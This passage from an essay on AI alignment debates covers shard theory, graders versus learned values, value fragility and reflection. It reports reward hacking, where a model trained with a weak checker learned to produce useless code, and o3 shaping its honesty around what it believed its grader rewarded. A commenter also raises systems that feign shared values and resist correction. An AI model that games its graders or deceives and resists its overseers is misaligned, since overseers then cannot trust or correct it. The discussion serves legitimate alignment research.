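Turner also tests the usual argument on himself. He cares about his brother but understands his brother's values imperfectly. If optimisation magnifies every imperfection, then a Turner who lived long enough to become extremely capable should expect to bring about a future his brother would hate. He finds this plainly wrong. When he imagines the choices he would face, he sees that he wouldn't make himself into someone who would do that. He also wouldn't rate a huge number of self-improvement plans and pick the top one, because he already knows that this is a bad way to choose.

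Turner wrote the argument as a dialogue with an imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replies that evolution selected people to care for their relatives. Turner answers that this explains where the caring came from but not how it works. If an imperfect mechanism can produce lasting care in people, something must be wrong with the claim that only a perfect one will do.

The example is good evidence against that claim at ordinary levels of ability but much weaker evidence at extreme levels, because it relies on a person with ordinary abilities predicting what a vastly more capable version of himself would do. Turner acknowledges that it may be hard to make people more intelligent without changing their values, and he later called his presentation somewhat confused.

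### Wrong values can also steer well

Shah mainly objects that any useful and highly capable AI will act on strongly selected plans, whatever its design. If the selection favours something slightly different from what people want, the outcome will be bad. An agent with a grader may trick the grader, and an agent that people have tried to instil values in may have the wrong values. Shah imagines a boy who was meant to value hard work but values difficult challenges instead, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades keep falling.

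Turner replied that this treats very different flaws alike. An agent that lacks a diamond rule will miss some opportunities to make diamonds, but it won't fill the universe with something else. Shah agreed that a missing rule is fairly harmless, but he worried about rules that concern the wrong thing. If developers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones during training and reward the agent for it, the agent may learn to value pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may one day cover the universe in clear quartz.

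Byrnes made the same objection from the programmer's point of view. An agent that cares about diamonds as it understands them sees no conflict in its plans, but its programmer may understand diamonds differently and regard the agent's clever idea as an exploit. Byrnes argued that Turner's design only moves this conflict "off-stage".

I think this objection succeeds against the claim that an agent's values needn't be accurate, though not against Turner's narrower claim about self-deception. An agent has reason to avoid mistakes it would recognise as mistakes, but that doesn't give it a reason to avoid outcomes that it wants and people don't.

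The boundary between these cases can be unclear even to the agent. Shah imagines a diamond-making AI that could save energy by allowing a few more impurities. It works at such a scale that saving even 0.001 per cent would be huge, so it has a strong incentive to work out whether the result would still count as diamond. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's view in the discussion, thought such an AI would be careful. It might, for example, accept 99.9 per cent purity only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold again. That would protect the AI's current idea of a diamond, whether or not its makers had the same idea in mind.

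### Is the difference in the design or the training?

Turner sketched a program for an agent with values. The program starts with a plan to do nothing and generates five possible changes. It predicts the consequences of each, accepts the first one that is an improvement according to its diamond value, then repeats. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary search for a high grade and asked what would make it different.

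Turner admitted he had no satisfactory definition. His best answer was that the two kinds of agent would think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman rate plans differently, but they also think of different plans because they have spent years learning about different things. Likewise, an agent rewarded for getting high grades would have learned tricks for influencing the grader, while one rewarded for making diamonds would mostly have ideas about diamonds.

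This is plausible, but as Shah pointed out, it makes safety depend on the agent's training history, which Turner's argument had set aside. Training is itself a search for whatever earns reward. In Reddy and Karmakar's programming experiment, reinforcement learning drove a model towards useless code because a weak checker scored it well, even though nobody had designed the model to want high scores.

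Turner argues that a training reward has to be right only in situations that actually occur, and only until the agent is capable enough to protect its own values, whereas a grader has to be right about every plan the actor could devise. If a reward is wrong in one situation in a billion, a million training episodes that don't seek out the error have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, but an actor that can search all the possibilities will find it. If the error does turn up in training, though, the reward will make the behaviour that caused it more common, so later episodes will be more likely to include it.

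Foster summed up the case for values by saying that they require less of developers. Developers who use a grader have to make the actor care about the grades and also make the grader impossible to exploit, while developers who instil a value only have to make the agent care about the right thing. Shah replied that instilling good values and building a good grader are both hard because people can't accurately judge what an AI's plans will do. If they could, they would be able to do both.

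By the end, Foster agreed that the advantage of values wasn't obvious, though he still found them more promising. Shah said that if he had to choose now, he would pick the grader, mainly because developers don't yet know what they want an AI to value. A grader can leave that decision open by favouring plans that help people work it out.

### Reflection might produce a maximiser

Even if an agent's values start out as loose influences, they may not stay that way. Thane Ruthenis, another critic of shard theory, imagines that the hard-working boy has to leave school during a pandemic and study by video on a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes and never tells him off. Few of his habits apply there, so to keep working he has to notice what they were for, adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal and plan for it. Ruthenis thinks that capable agents will do this with all their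 values and eventually combine them into something they can maximise. A kind person may similarly turn a few humane impulses into a strict moral theory and become a well-meaning extremist.

Turner partly agrees. Suppose an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, and thoughts of dogs keep distracting it from its work. It could have more of both if it settled on a consistent way to trade them off, so he expects many such agents to end up with something like a score. But the agent would choose that score based on what it already cares about. If it could foresee that maximising a score would fill the universe with tiny objects that barely counted as dogs, it would reject that score.

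The researcher Wei Dai doubted that this is enough protection. The influences might choose badly because they aren't very intelligent, or they might choose a score that suits the AI and not people. Competition could also force an AI to become a maximiser before it was ready. Turner's argument covers only consequences that the agent foresees, but the theorems about proxies in earlier sections are mostly about unforeseen ones.

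In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner describes how developers might train an AI to care about diamonds. They would give it a series of tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning chess games and solving difficult mazes, rewarding it each time it succeeded and so came near a diamond. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares of MIRI objects that such an AI would acquire many other goals, such as understanding the world, being close to diamonds or collecting glittering things. He argues that nothing guarantees that its concern for diamonds would prevail when it reflected on these goals and resolved their conflicts.

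Turner replied that the AI would oppose any settlement that led to fewer diamonds if caring about diamonds was the main influence on its decisions at that point. He accepted that training might fail to produce a proper concern for diamonds, and called this one of the main ways his story could go wrong. He stressed that he wasn't trying to build a pure diamond maximiser, because he thinks it would be extremely hard to make an agent that, after reflection, cared about only one such quantity.

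His reply depends on which influences are involved in the reflection. A commenter on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* suggested that the influences most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power, would have an advantage. The commenter has an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it, but doesn't regard eating it as a moral good, and so plans around the urge. An AI might likewise plan around the safety habits it learned in training.

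### Does anyone have to be attacking?

In 2023 a LessWrong user called DragonGod asked why a powerful AI's safety properties should have to withstand an adversary. ChatGPT's restrictions have to, because some users try to break them. But if an AI is trying to break its own safety properties, its makers have already failed, so DragonGod wanted to know where the adversarial pressure would come from in an AI that was otherwise safe.

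A user called DaemonicSigil answered that it would come from the AI's own planning. An agent might have one network that predicts what will happen, one that suggests actions and one that estimates how good the results would be. The agent searches through possible futures and picks the one with the highest estimate. If some bad futures have very high estimates, a good search will tend to find them, even though no part of the agent is malicious. Another commenter compared this to a role-playing game in which the players discover that bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion make an enormous explosion, and then use the trick on every enemy, even though they aren't trying to ruin the game.

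Foster replied that planning is a tool an agent uses for its own purposes. Someone who wants a million dollars doesn't normally look for the easiest way to convince themselves they have it. DaemonicSigil agreed and offered a harder example, in which an agent's values don't distinguish diamonds from "Liemonds", fakes that are much cheaper to make. Reflection may stop the agent from studying dangerous persuasive schemes, but not from making Liemonds, because they are just as good by its own values.

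Foster thought the agent would probably never make Liemonds, because its training taught it the steps that lead to diamonds, and making Liemonds takes different steps. He compared this to choosing pictures with an unreliable face detector. If you search all possible images for the highest score, you may well find something that isn't a face, but the best of many pictures from a program that has learned to draw faces will almost certainly be a face.

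This resembles the protection a quantilizer offers, with the agent's habits of thought as the base distribution. If one idea in a billion is a disastrous exploit, an agent that considers 10,000 ideas per decision will choose an exploit at most once in 100,000 decisions. An agent that considers 10 billion will almost certainly come across one. The protection also weakens if the agent learns to generate ideas that score highly, because exploits may then stop being rare.

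DaemonicSigil expected a very intelligent agent to think of Liemonds anyway, as an inventor thinks of a machine that nobody has built. Developers want a highly capable AI to have ideas that were absent from its training, and it is hard to see why it would have only harmless ones.

Humans are evidence for both sides. One answer to DragonGod pointed out that human values work reasonably well without being robust to every possible input. In an earlier discussion with Turner, Wei Dai observed that people also talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies, sometimes while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner thought that persuasion by other people caused most of these cases, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

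### What would settle it

The two sides disagree most about whether agents search harder for flaws in their own values as they become more capable. To test this, researchers could train agents to pursue a goal in a simulated world and include a counterfeit that scores the same as the real thing under the agents' values. The counterfeit would be easy to make but would never appear in training. They would then give the agents more and more time to plan. A consistently low share of plans using the counterfeit would support Foster, while a steadily rising share would favour DaemonicSigil's view.

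In a second version, the agents could be told that the counterfeit isn't what their makers intended. An agent that then avoided it would be treating its own values as fallible, which is more than Turner's argument requires. If the agent kept using it, that would confirm Byrnes's point that an agent and its programmer can disagree about what counts as an exploit.

Turner told Shah that he expected developers not to end up with agents that care about grades, even if they used graders in training. The 2026 experiments by Højmark and colleagues count against this, since later versions of o3 sided more with whatever they believed their grader wanted. But the experiments measured how the models responded to an outside grader, not whether they looked for flaws in their own values, so they leave the disagreement between Foster and DaemonicSigil open.

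Developers can also bring back the problem after training by drawing a thousand plans from an agent with good but imperfect values and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. The agent's reluctance to fool itself offers little protection, because the agent doesn't make the final choice.

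## Do human values themselves survive strong optimisation?

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile as well as complicated. Unless whatever shapes the future has inherited those values in detail, he expects the future to contain almost nothing that people would find worthwhile. Losing one component can be enough. He imagines minds that have nearly all of human value but lack a single part:

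- Without boredom, a mind finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.
- Without any concern for what its feelings are about, a mind enjoys the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but has done neither.
- Without any value placed on conscious experience, a mind makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a mind is possible.

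He doesn't think every omission would be this costly, only that several would.

Yudkowsky thinks human boredom is just one of the things evolution happened to produce, so an intelligent mind need not get bored. An efficient optimiser explores only while it expects to gain from exploring. If it has a million days ahead of it and a thousand experiences to choose from, it can try each one for a day and spend the other 99.9 per cent of its time repeating the best.

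A simple model shows how much value this would lose. Suppose there are a million possible experiences, whose quality w is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and a million hours to divide among them. By the true value, t hours of an experience are worth w·√t, so each further hour adds less than the one before. The proxy scores them as w·tᵃ. It matches the true value when a is 0.5 and leaves out boredom when a is 1. When a is below 1, maximising the proxy gives each experience time in proportion to w^(1/(1−a)), because with that division an extra hour would add the same score wherever it was spent.

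| a in the proxy | Share of the best attainable true value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 100% |
| 0.9 | 87% |
| 0.99 | 36% |
| 0.999 | 12% |
| 1 (no boredom) | 0.1% |

The last row supports Yudkowsky, since a mind without boredom loses nearly all the value. But the loss in the second row is surprisingly small. With a at 0.9, ten times as many hours of the same experience count for 7.9 times as much, when they should count for only 3.2 times as much. That is a large error, yet it loses only 13 per cent of the value. So these values are fragile if boredom disappears, but fairly tolerant of boredom that is too weak.

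### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Carlsmith separated several claims that people tend to run together when they call values fragile. Three of them matter most here:

- **Value fragility:** if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised intensely for one agent's values will be poor by the other's.
- **Non-convergence:** agents who start out slightly different will still have different values after they have reflected on them.
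- **Extreme optimisation:** capable agents with advanced technology really will optimise hard enough for such differences to matter.

None of these implies another. Reflection might lead nearly everyone to the same values, yet a machine with slightly different ones could still ruin the future. Or people might never agree but be quite happy in each other's ideal worlds, like the two people in Neth's example who weight happiness and beauty slightly differently. Neither possibility determines how hard anyone will optimise. A society of quantilizers could have fragile values and lasting disagreements without ever reaching the extremes where their values clash. Extreme optimisation does no harm among agents who all want the same thing.

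The claims also matter in different cases. To conclude that one person's ideal future would be terrible for another, we need both value fragility and non-convergence. Extreme optimisation matters to whether anyone would bring such a future about. An AI can be dangerous even if non-convergence is false. As Carlsmith points out, if an AI fills the world with paperclips, the outcome is no better because it would have chosen staples after more thought.

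He thinks the strongest form of non-convergence is probably false, because he expects slightly different versions of the same person to often end up with the same values. Fragility also has clear exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be delighted with a paperclip maximiser's world, though the maximiser would be appalled by a world with only one. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, because none of these suffer.

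The general argument for fragility is also incomplete. The closest thing to a formal version that Carlsmith found is based on extremal failure. If the correlation between two sets of values breaks down outside the familiar range, the top-scoring option by one set will be no better than a random option by the other. This argument requires the correlation to vanish completely, and he notes that when and why it would still needs to be explained. The theorems about catastrophic proxies don't help, because they show that disastrous near misses exist, not that they are common.

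### Are people safe for one another?

The argument applies to people as well as machines, as Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experience for ever, or with lives spent inside machines that simulate good experiences. Yudkowsky considers both outcomes nearly worthless. If these friends still held their views after reflection, they would be dangerous to Yudkowsky in the same way as a paperclip maximiser.

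People with similar values can also want opposite extremes. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, Carlsmith suggests, the first group would aim for universal bliss and the second for nothingness. He quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines that share a track through the middle of a city. It doesn't matter which train you take until the lines separate and head to opposite sides of the map.

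Total and average utilitarianism diverge in this way. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* explains that the total view seeks the largest sum of well-being, whereas the average view considers well-being per individual. The total is the average multiplied by the number of people, so both views rank outcomes identically when the population is fixed. Suppose an optimiser has a million units of resources to share out, and a person who receives r units has a well-being of √r − 1. Both views recommend equal shares for any given population. The table shows what happens when the optimiser may also choose the population. Each percentage compares the result with the best possible result within the same limits, as measured by the view used to judge it.

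| Population allowed | Average view chooses | Total view chooses | Average view's choice, judged by the total view | Total view's choice, judged by the average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 900 to 1,100 | 900 | 1,100 | 91% | 90% |
| 500 to 2,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 51% | 49% |
| Any | 1 | 250,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

With no limit on the population, maximising average welfare gives everything to one extremely happy person, while maximising total welfare creates 250,000 people whose lives are only just worth living. Each result is almost worthless by the other view. No amount of data from a world of exactly 1,000 people could have revealed this disagreement.

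An optimiser might also choose what kinds of beings exist. AI Frontiers argues that the total view could imply that humans should be replaced with AIs, because it counts well-being equally regardless of species. The average view could imply the same if AIs were happier than people.

Carlsmith extends the argument to a single person over time. If small differences in values are enough to ruin everything, you can't trust even yourself after you have read a book or fallen in love, since your values may have shifted slightly. The only safe ruler of the universe would be you as you are now. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips. But avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting one of the assumptions behind it or showing that people are alike in some way that prevents the divergence. If there is a good reason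 to reject the conclusion for people, it may apply to some AIs too.

One commenter thought ordinary life already refuted the strong version. If sharing the world with powerful beings who have different values were dangerous, population growth should make each of us worse off, yet it has probably made most people richer. Byrnes replied that everyday life is nothing like the extremes in question. In everyday life, people's concerns overlap (nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere), and most people care at least a little about others. Both points seem right. Everyday life shows that people with different values can coexist under moderate optimisation, but it doesn't show what would happen if one person had unlimited power.

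### Does a near miss lose everything?

The AI researcher Katja Grace wasn't convinced that a slightly wrong description of human values would lead to a worthless future. In the usual examples, somebody writes the description by hand and leaves out something as basic as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system's model of a face is also imperfect, but it is unlikely to leave out something so basic. She expects learned values to be much closer to human values than hand-written ones.

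Wentworth replied that "slightly" depends on how we measure distance. Two descriptions that seem nearly identical to people may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and vice versa. Shah countered that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar. He predicted that systems trained on richer data would share people's concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, and doubted that anyone could check whether the concepts matched.

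A commenter suggested asking an image classifier for the most cat-like picture possible and seeing whether it looks like a cat. Researchers had already tried similar searches and found that simply adjusting an image to make part of a network respond as strongly as possible tends to produce noise and meaningless patterns. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same effect with apples, where the classifier's concept agrees with ours on natural photographs but diverges quickly under optimisation. Fort and colleagues narrowed this gap by training classifiers on the same image at several resolutions at once and requiring consistent answers across them. The resulting concepts were much closer to human ones, and people could make sense of the changes needed to fool the classifiers. This is encouraging for Grace's view, though with images we can at least check the result by looking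 at it.

Her other objection is that a near miss would be permanent only if an AI took over suddenly. Otherwise people can keep correcting it. Many people, companies and political movements already have aims that differ from everyone else's, and laws and social pressure keep most of them roughly in line. The outcome then depends on whether correction keeps up with AI's growing influence. Suppose the harm is proportional to AI's influence multiplied by the remaining error in its values. If its influence doubles each year and people halve the error each year, the harm stays constant. If they remove only a third of the error each year, the harm grows by a third each year.

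A commenter objected that some systems might only pretend to share human values. Training would then do nothing to keep their real values close to human ones, so those values could be completely wrong instead of slightly wrong. Such a system would also be harder to correct, because it would have reason to resist. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for systems whose errors people can see and still fix.

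### Values that leave room for others

Whether a near miss is disastrous also depends on how much people want. Carlsmith notes that an agent might get 99 per cent of what it wants from modest resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. Values that saturate in this way are much easier to satisfy in a world that someone else controls, provided that whoever controls it cares about others at all.

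For example, suppose an optimiser values its share of the world's resources in proportion to the size of that share, but also gives 1 per cent weight to Beth's satisfaction. If Beth's share is s, her satisfaction is s/(s + 0.000001), so she is half satisfied with a millionth of the resources. The optimiser then does best by giving her about a ten-thousandth, which makes her 99 per cent satisfied. If Beth instead wanted as much as possible, with satisfaction proportional to her share, the optimiser would give her nothing, because each unit would be worth a hundred times more in its own hands. A little kindness is therefore enough only for people whose values saturate.

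The optimiser also has to get Beth's values right. Carlsmith warns that an agent trying to be kind may not know how, or may mix in its own ideas of what is good for her. Letting people look after their own share avoids some of these problems. A commenter on his essay imagined agents that each want the others to optimise their own parts of the world, and even help them protect those parts. Each agent could optimise its own part as hard as it liked. Values that included this respect for autonomy wouldn't be fragile, but the commenter wasn't sure whether the respect would survive reflection.

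Sharing power among many agents might help for similar reasons. Another commenter suggested that agents who depend on one another have an incentive to reward considerate behaviour, and that one agent may notice something another has overlooked. On this view, value is somewhat fragile, and several independent attempts make it more likely that one goes well. Carlsmith hadn't found a strong argument for this hope. If a thousand agents divided up the universe and each filled its own part with something worthless to us, we would be no better off than if a single agent had filled all of it that way.

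### Have AI systems found a natural idea of the good?

The researcher Davidad, who directs a programme on safeguarded AI at the British government research agency ARIA, used to be much more worried about AI than he is now. He says AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, showed him that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without gaining any wisdom. Over 2025 and 2026 he became convinced that language models are different. In a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, he said that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models had grasped the "natural abstraction" of what it means to be good. By "natural abstraction" he means a concept that many kinds of minds would arrive at independently.

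Davidad's explanation is that the most efficient way to become capable is to learn practically all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent. He pictures good values as a basin where everything inside rolls towards the same low point. He agrees with the pessimists that the basin is small in one sense, because describing a starting point inside it might take gigabits of information. An AI trained only by trial and error would almost certainly miss it. But human writings contain that information, so a model trained on them starts in the right area. He expects such models to become better as they improve themselves, though he puts the risk at 5 to 8 per cent and considers that unacceptable.

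In Carlsmith's terms, Davidad rejects non-convergence, since he expects different paths of reflection to lead to the same place. He also hopes that good agents won't optimise so hard that small differences become dangerous. He regards optimising one-dimensional measures of the world as "essentially, the root of all evil". So even if he is right, it doesn't follow that maximising a score extracted from one of these models would be safe.

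The evidence for convergence is hard to assess. According to one LessWrong user's summary, Davidad seems to have changed his mind mostly by talking to language models for thousands of hours, and he thinks existing tests don't measure goodness well. The user thought that either Davidad is right and the hardest part of the problem is nearly solved, or the models have persuaded an unusually careful expert of something false. Others doubted that today's good behaviour would last as systems changed, and one compared judging current systems to judging a brain before the prefrontal cortex had evolved.

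Understanding what is good is also different from caring about it. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 understood honesty well enough to be honest on demand, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought its grader rewarded. Another commenter saw no reason to expect only one basin. If there are several, a model could improve steadily and still settle in one that people wouldn't have chosen.

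People may also disagree about whether the future Davidad describes is desirable. He thinks keeping most of the future under recognisably human control would be a mistake, and that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Someone who expects to go on caring about humanity in particular could accept all his predictions about AI and still regard the result as a loss.

### What if there are no true values to miss?

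So far we have assumed that a person has one true value, V, even if nobody can write it down. The researcher Charlie Steiner rejects this assumption in *Goodhart: Endgame*. People are physical systems, and no part of the brain is labelled as the person's values. To infer what someone wants, we have to decide what counts as part of the person, which of their actions were mistakes, and what to do when they say different things on different days. Different choices lead to different answers, and we couldn't learn which choices were correct even from a complete scan of the brain.

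Steiner calls the usual picture, in which a proxy misses a fixed target, "Absolute Goodhart". In his alternative, "Relative Goodhart", we can compare a model of someone's values only with other models. The familiar arguments still apply, but they show how reasonable models diverge from one another under optimisation.

For example, suppose an AI plans a man's evenings using three models of what he wants. It bases one on what he does, one on what he says he wants and one on how he rates each evening the next day.

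| Evening | What he does | What he says | Next-day rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housework | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A film with a friend | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| A difficult book | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| An endless stream of videos made to hold his attention | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A pill that leaves him delighted with any evening | 4 | 2 | 10 |

All three models score the film above the housework, so on ordinary evenings it hardly matters which one the AI uses. But in the full list, the first model scores the videos highest, the second the book and the third the pill. If the AI instead picks the evening with the highest minimum score across the three models, it chooses the film. This choice is robust in the sense that it keeps the AI to options on which reasonable models still agree.

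Agreement between models isn't enough, because somebody has to decide which models to include. Adding a model that cared only about the man's productivity, for instance, could change the choice. Steiner thinks the AI should learn how people want it to model them. He counts it as a failure if the AI models them in a way they object to, settles disagreements between models in a way they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to say they have preferences. This is circular, since the AI has to model people to infer how they want to be modelled. Steiner accepts this, and says that wanting an AI to reason about us in a particular way needs no deeper justification.

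One commenter questioned whether the series weakened the usual argument, since Goodhart's law warns that optimisation can go wrong even in the best case, where true values exist, and the problem is at least as hard if they don't. Steiner answered that he was mainly objecting to measuring an AI's success against a unique standard. On his view, the problem is easier in one respect, because the AI only has to land somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of acceptable values rather than hit a vanishingly small target. In the example, the film is good enough under every model, though it is not the top choice under any of them.

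His approach is also cautious about anything new, which can be a drawback. In the comments on *Goodhart: Endgame*, a reader pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies. The models might then disagree about every option, and an AI that waited for agreement would do nothing.

### What would make people's values more robust?

If human values don't survive strong optimisation, people could try to change them, or at least work out what they are, before anyone optimises for them. The obvious way to start is by reflecting on them. Yudkowsky has long discussed a target called coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had more time to become the people they wished to be. One commenter recalled that the system, as originally designed, would check whether people's extrapolated wishes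 agreed and shut itself down if they didn't. That would be a sensible precaution, since nobody knows whether those wishes would agree.

Yudkowsky himself gives a reason for doubt, which Carlsmith applies to people. A false belief about the world leads to failed predictions, which let you correct it, but no experiment corrects your values in the same way. Reflection could therefore make each person's values more consistent without making different people's values more alike. Wei Dai adds that people don't know what they value in unfamiliar situations, and that deciding how to find out is a large philosophical project. An AI can't simply learn the answer from them, because they don't have it yet.

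Resolving contradictions doesn't settle what people should want either. Suppose that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dropping any one of these preferences makes the rest consistent:

- Without the preference for A over B, the best option is B.
- Without the preference for B over C, the best option is C.
- Without the preference for C over A, the best option is A.

Consistency alone doesn't favour any of them, so the outcome depends on which preference the person gives up. Becoming consistent may also remove some protection against strong optimisation. Carlsmith observes that it is unclear what it would mean to optimise contradictory values very hard. Once the values form a single score, an optimiser has a definite quantity to maximise.

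People could instead refuse extreme choices. Steiner wouldn't trust his own judgement of a situation that someone had selected because it made his judgements go strange, and would want an AI to avoid such situations. In the population example, this would mean keeping the number of people between 900 and 1,100, where following either view loses only about a tenth of the value as measured by the other.

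By the standards of either view, however, that limit gives up most of the achievable value. Within it, the highest possible average well-being is 32 and the highest total is about 32,000, compared with 999 and 250,000 when any population is allowed. If a coin toss decided which view controlled an unlimited choice, the expected average would be 500 and the expected total about 125,000. Someone who fully accepted either theory and didn't mind risk would therefore prefer the coin toss. People who would rather have the limit must be judging by something else that they value and that is missing from both theories, such as the ordinary conviction that both extremes would be terrible.

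Somebody still has to judge whether any of these changes is an improvement. If we ask people now, they may reject things they would come to appreciate. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay insisted on the right to be horrified by a strange future for as long as he pleased. Yudkowsky predicted that his horror wouldn't last very long, and added that nobody alive is competent to judge an entire future. But if we ask people afterwards, their approval may show only that the process changed them, as with the man who took the pill.

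Separate groups could reflect on their values by different methods, without an AI directing them, and then judge their own and each other's conclusions. If the groups largely agreed, and outsiders could follow their reasons, that would be some evidence that reflection had improved their values rather than merely replaced them, though all the groups might share the same biases. If they disagreed, no neutral judge could say which group was right, and an optimiser given any one group's conclusions would impose them on the rest.
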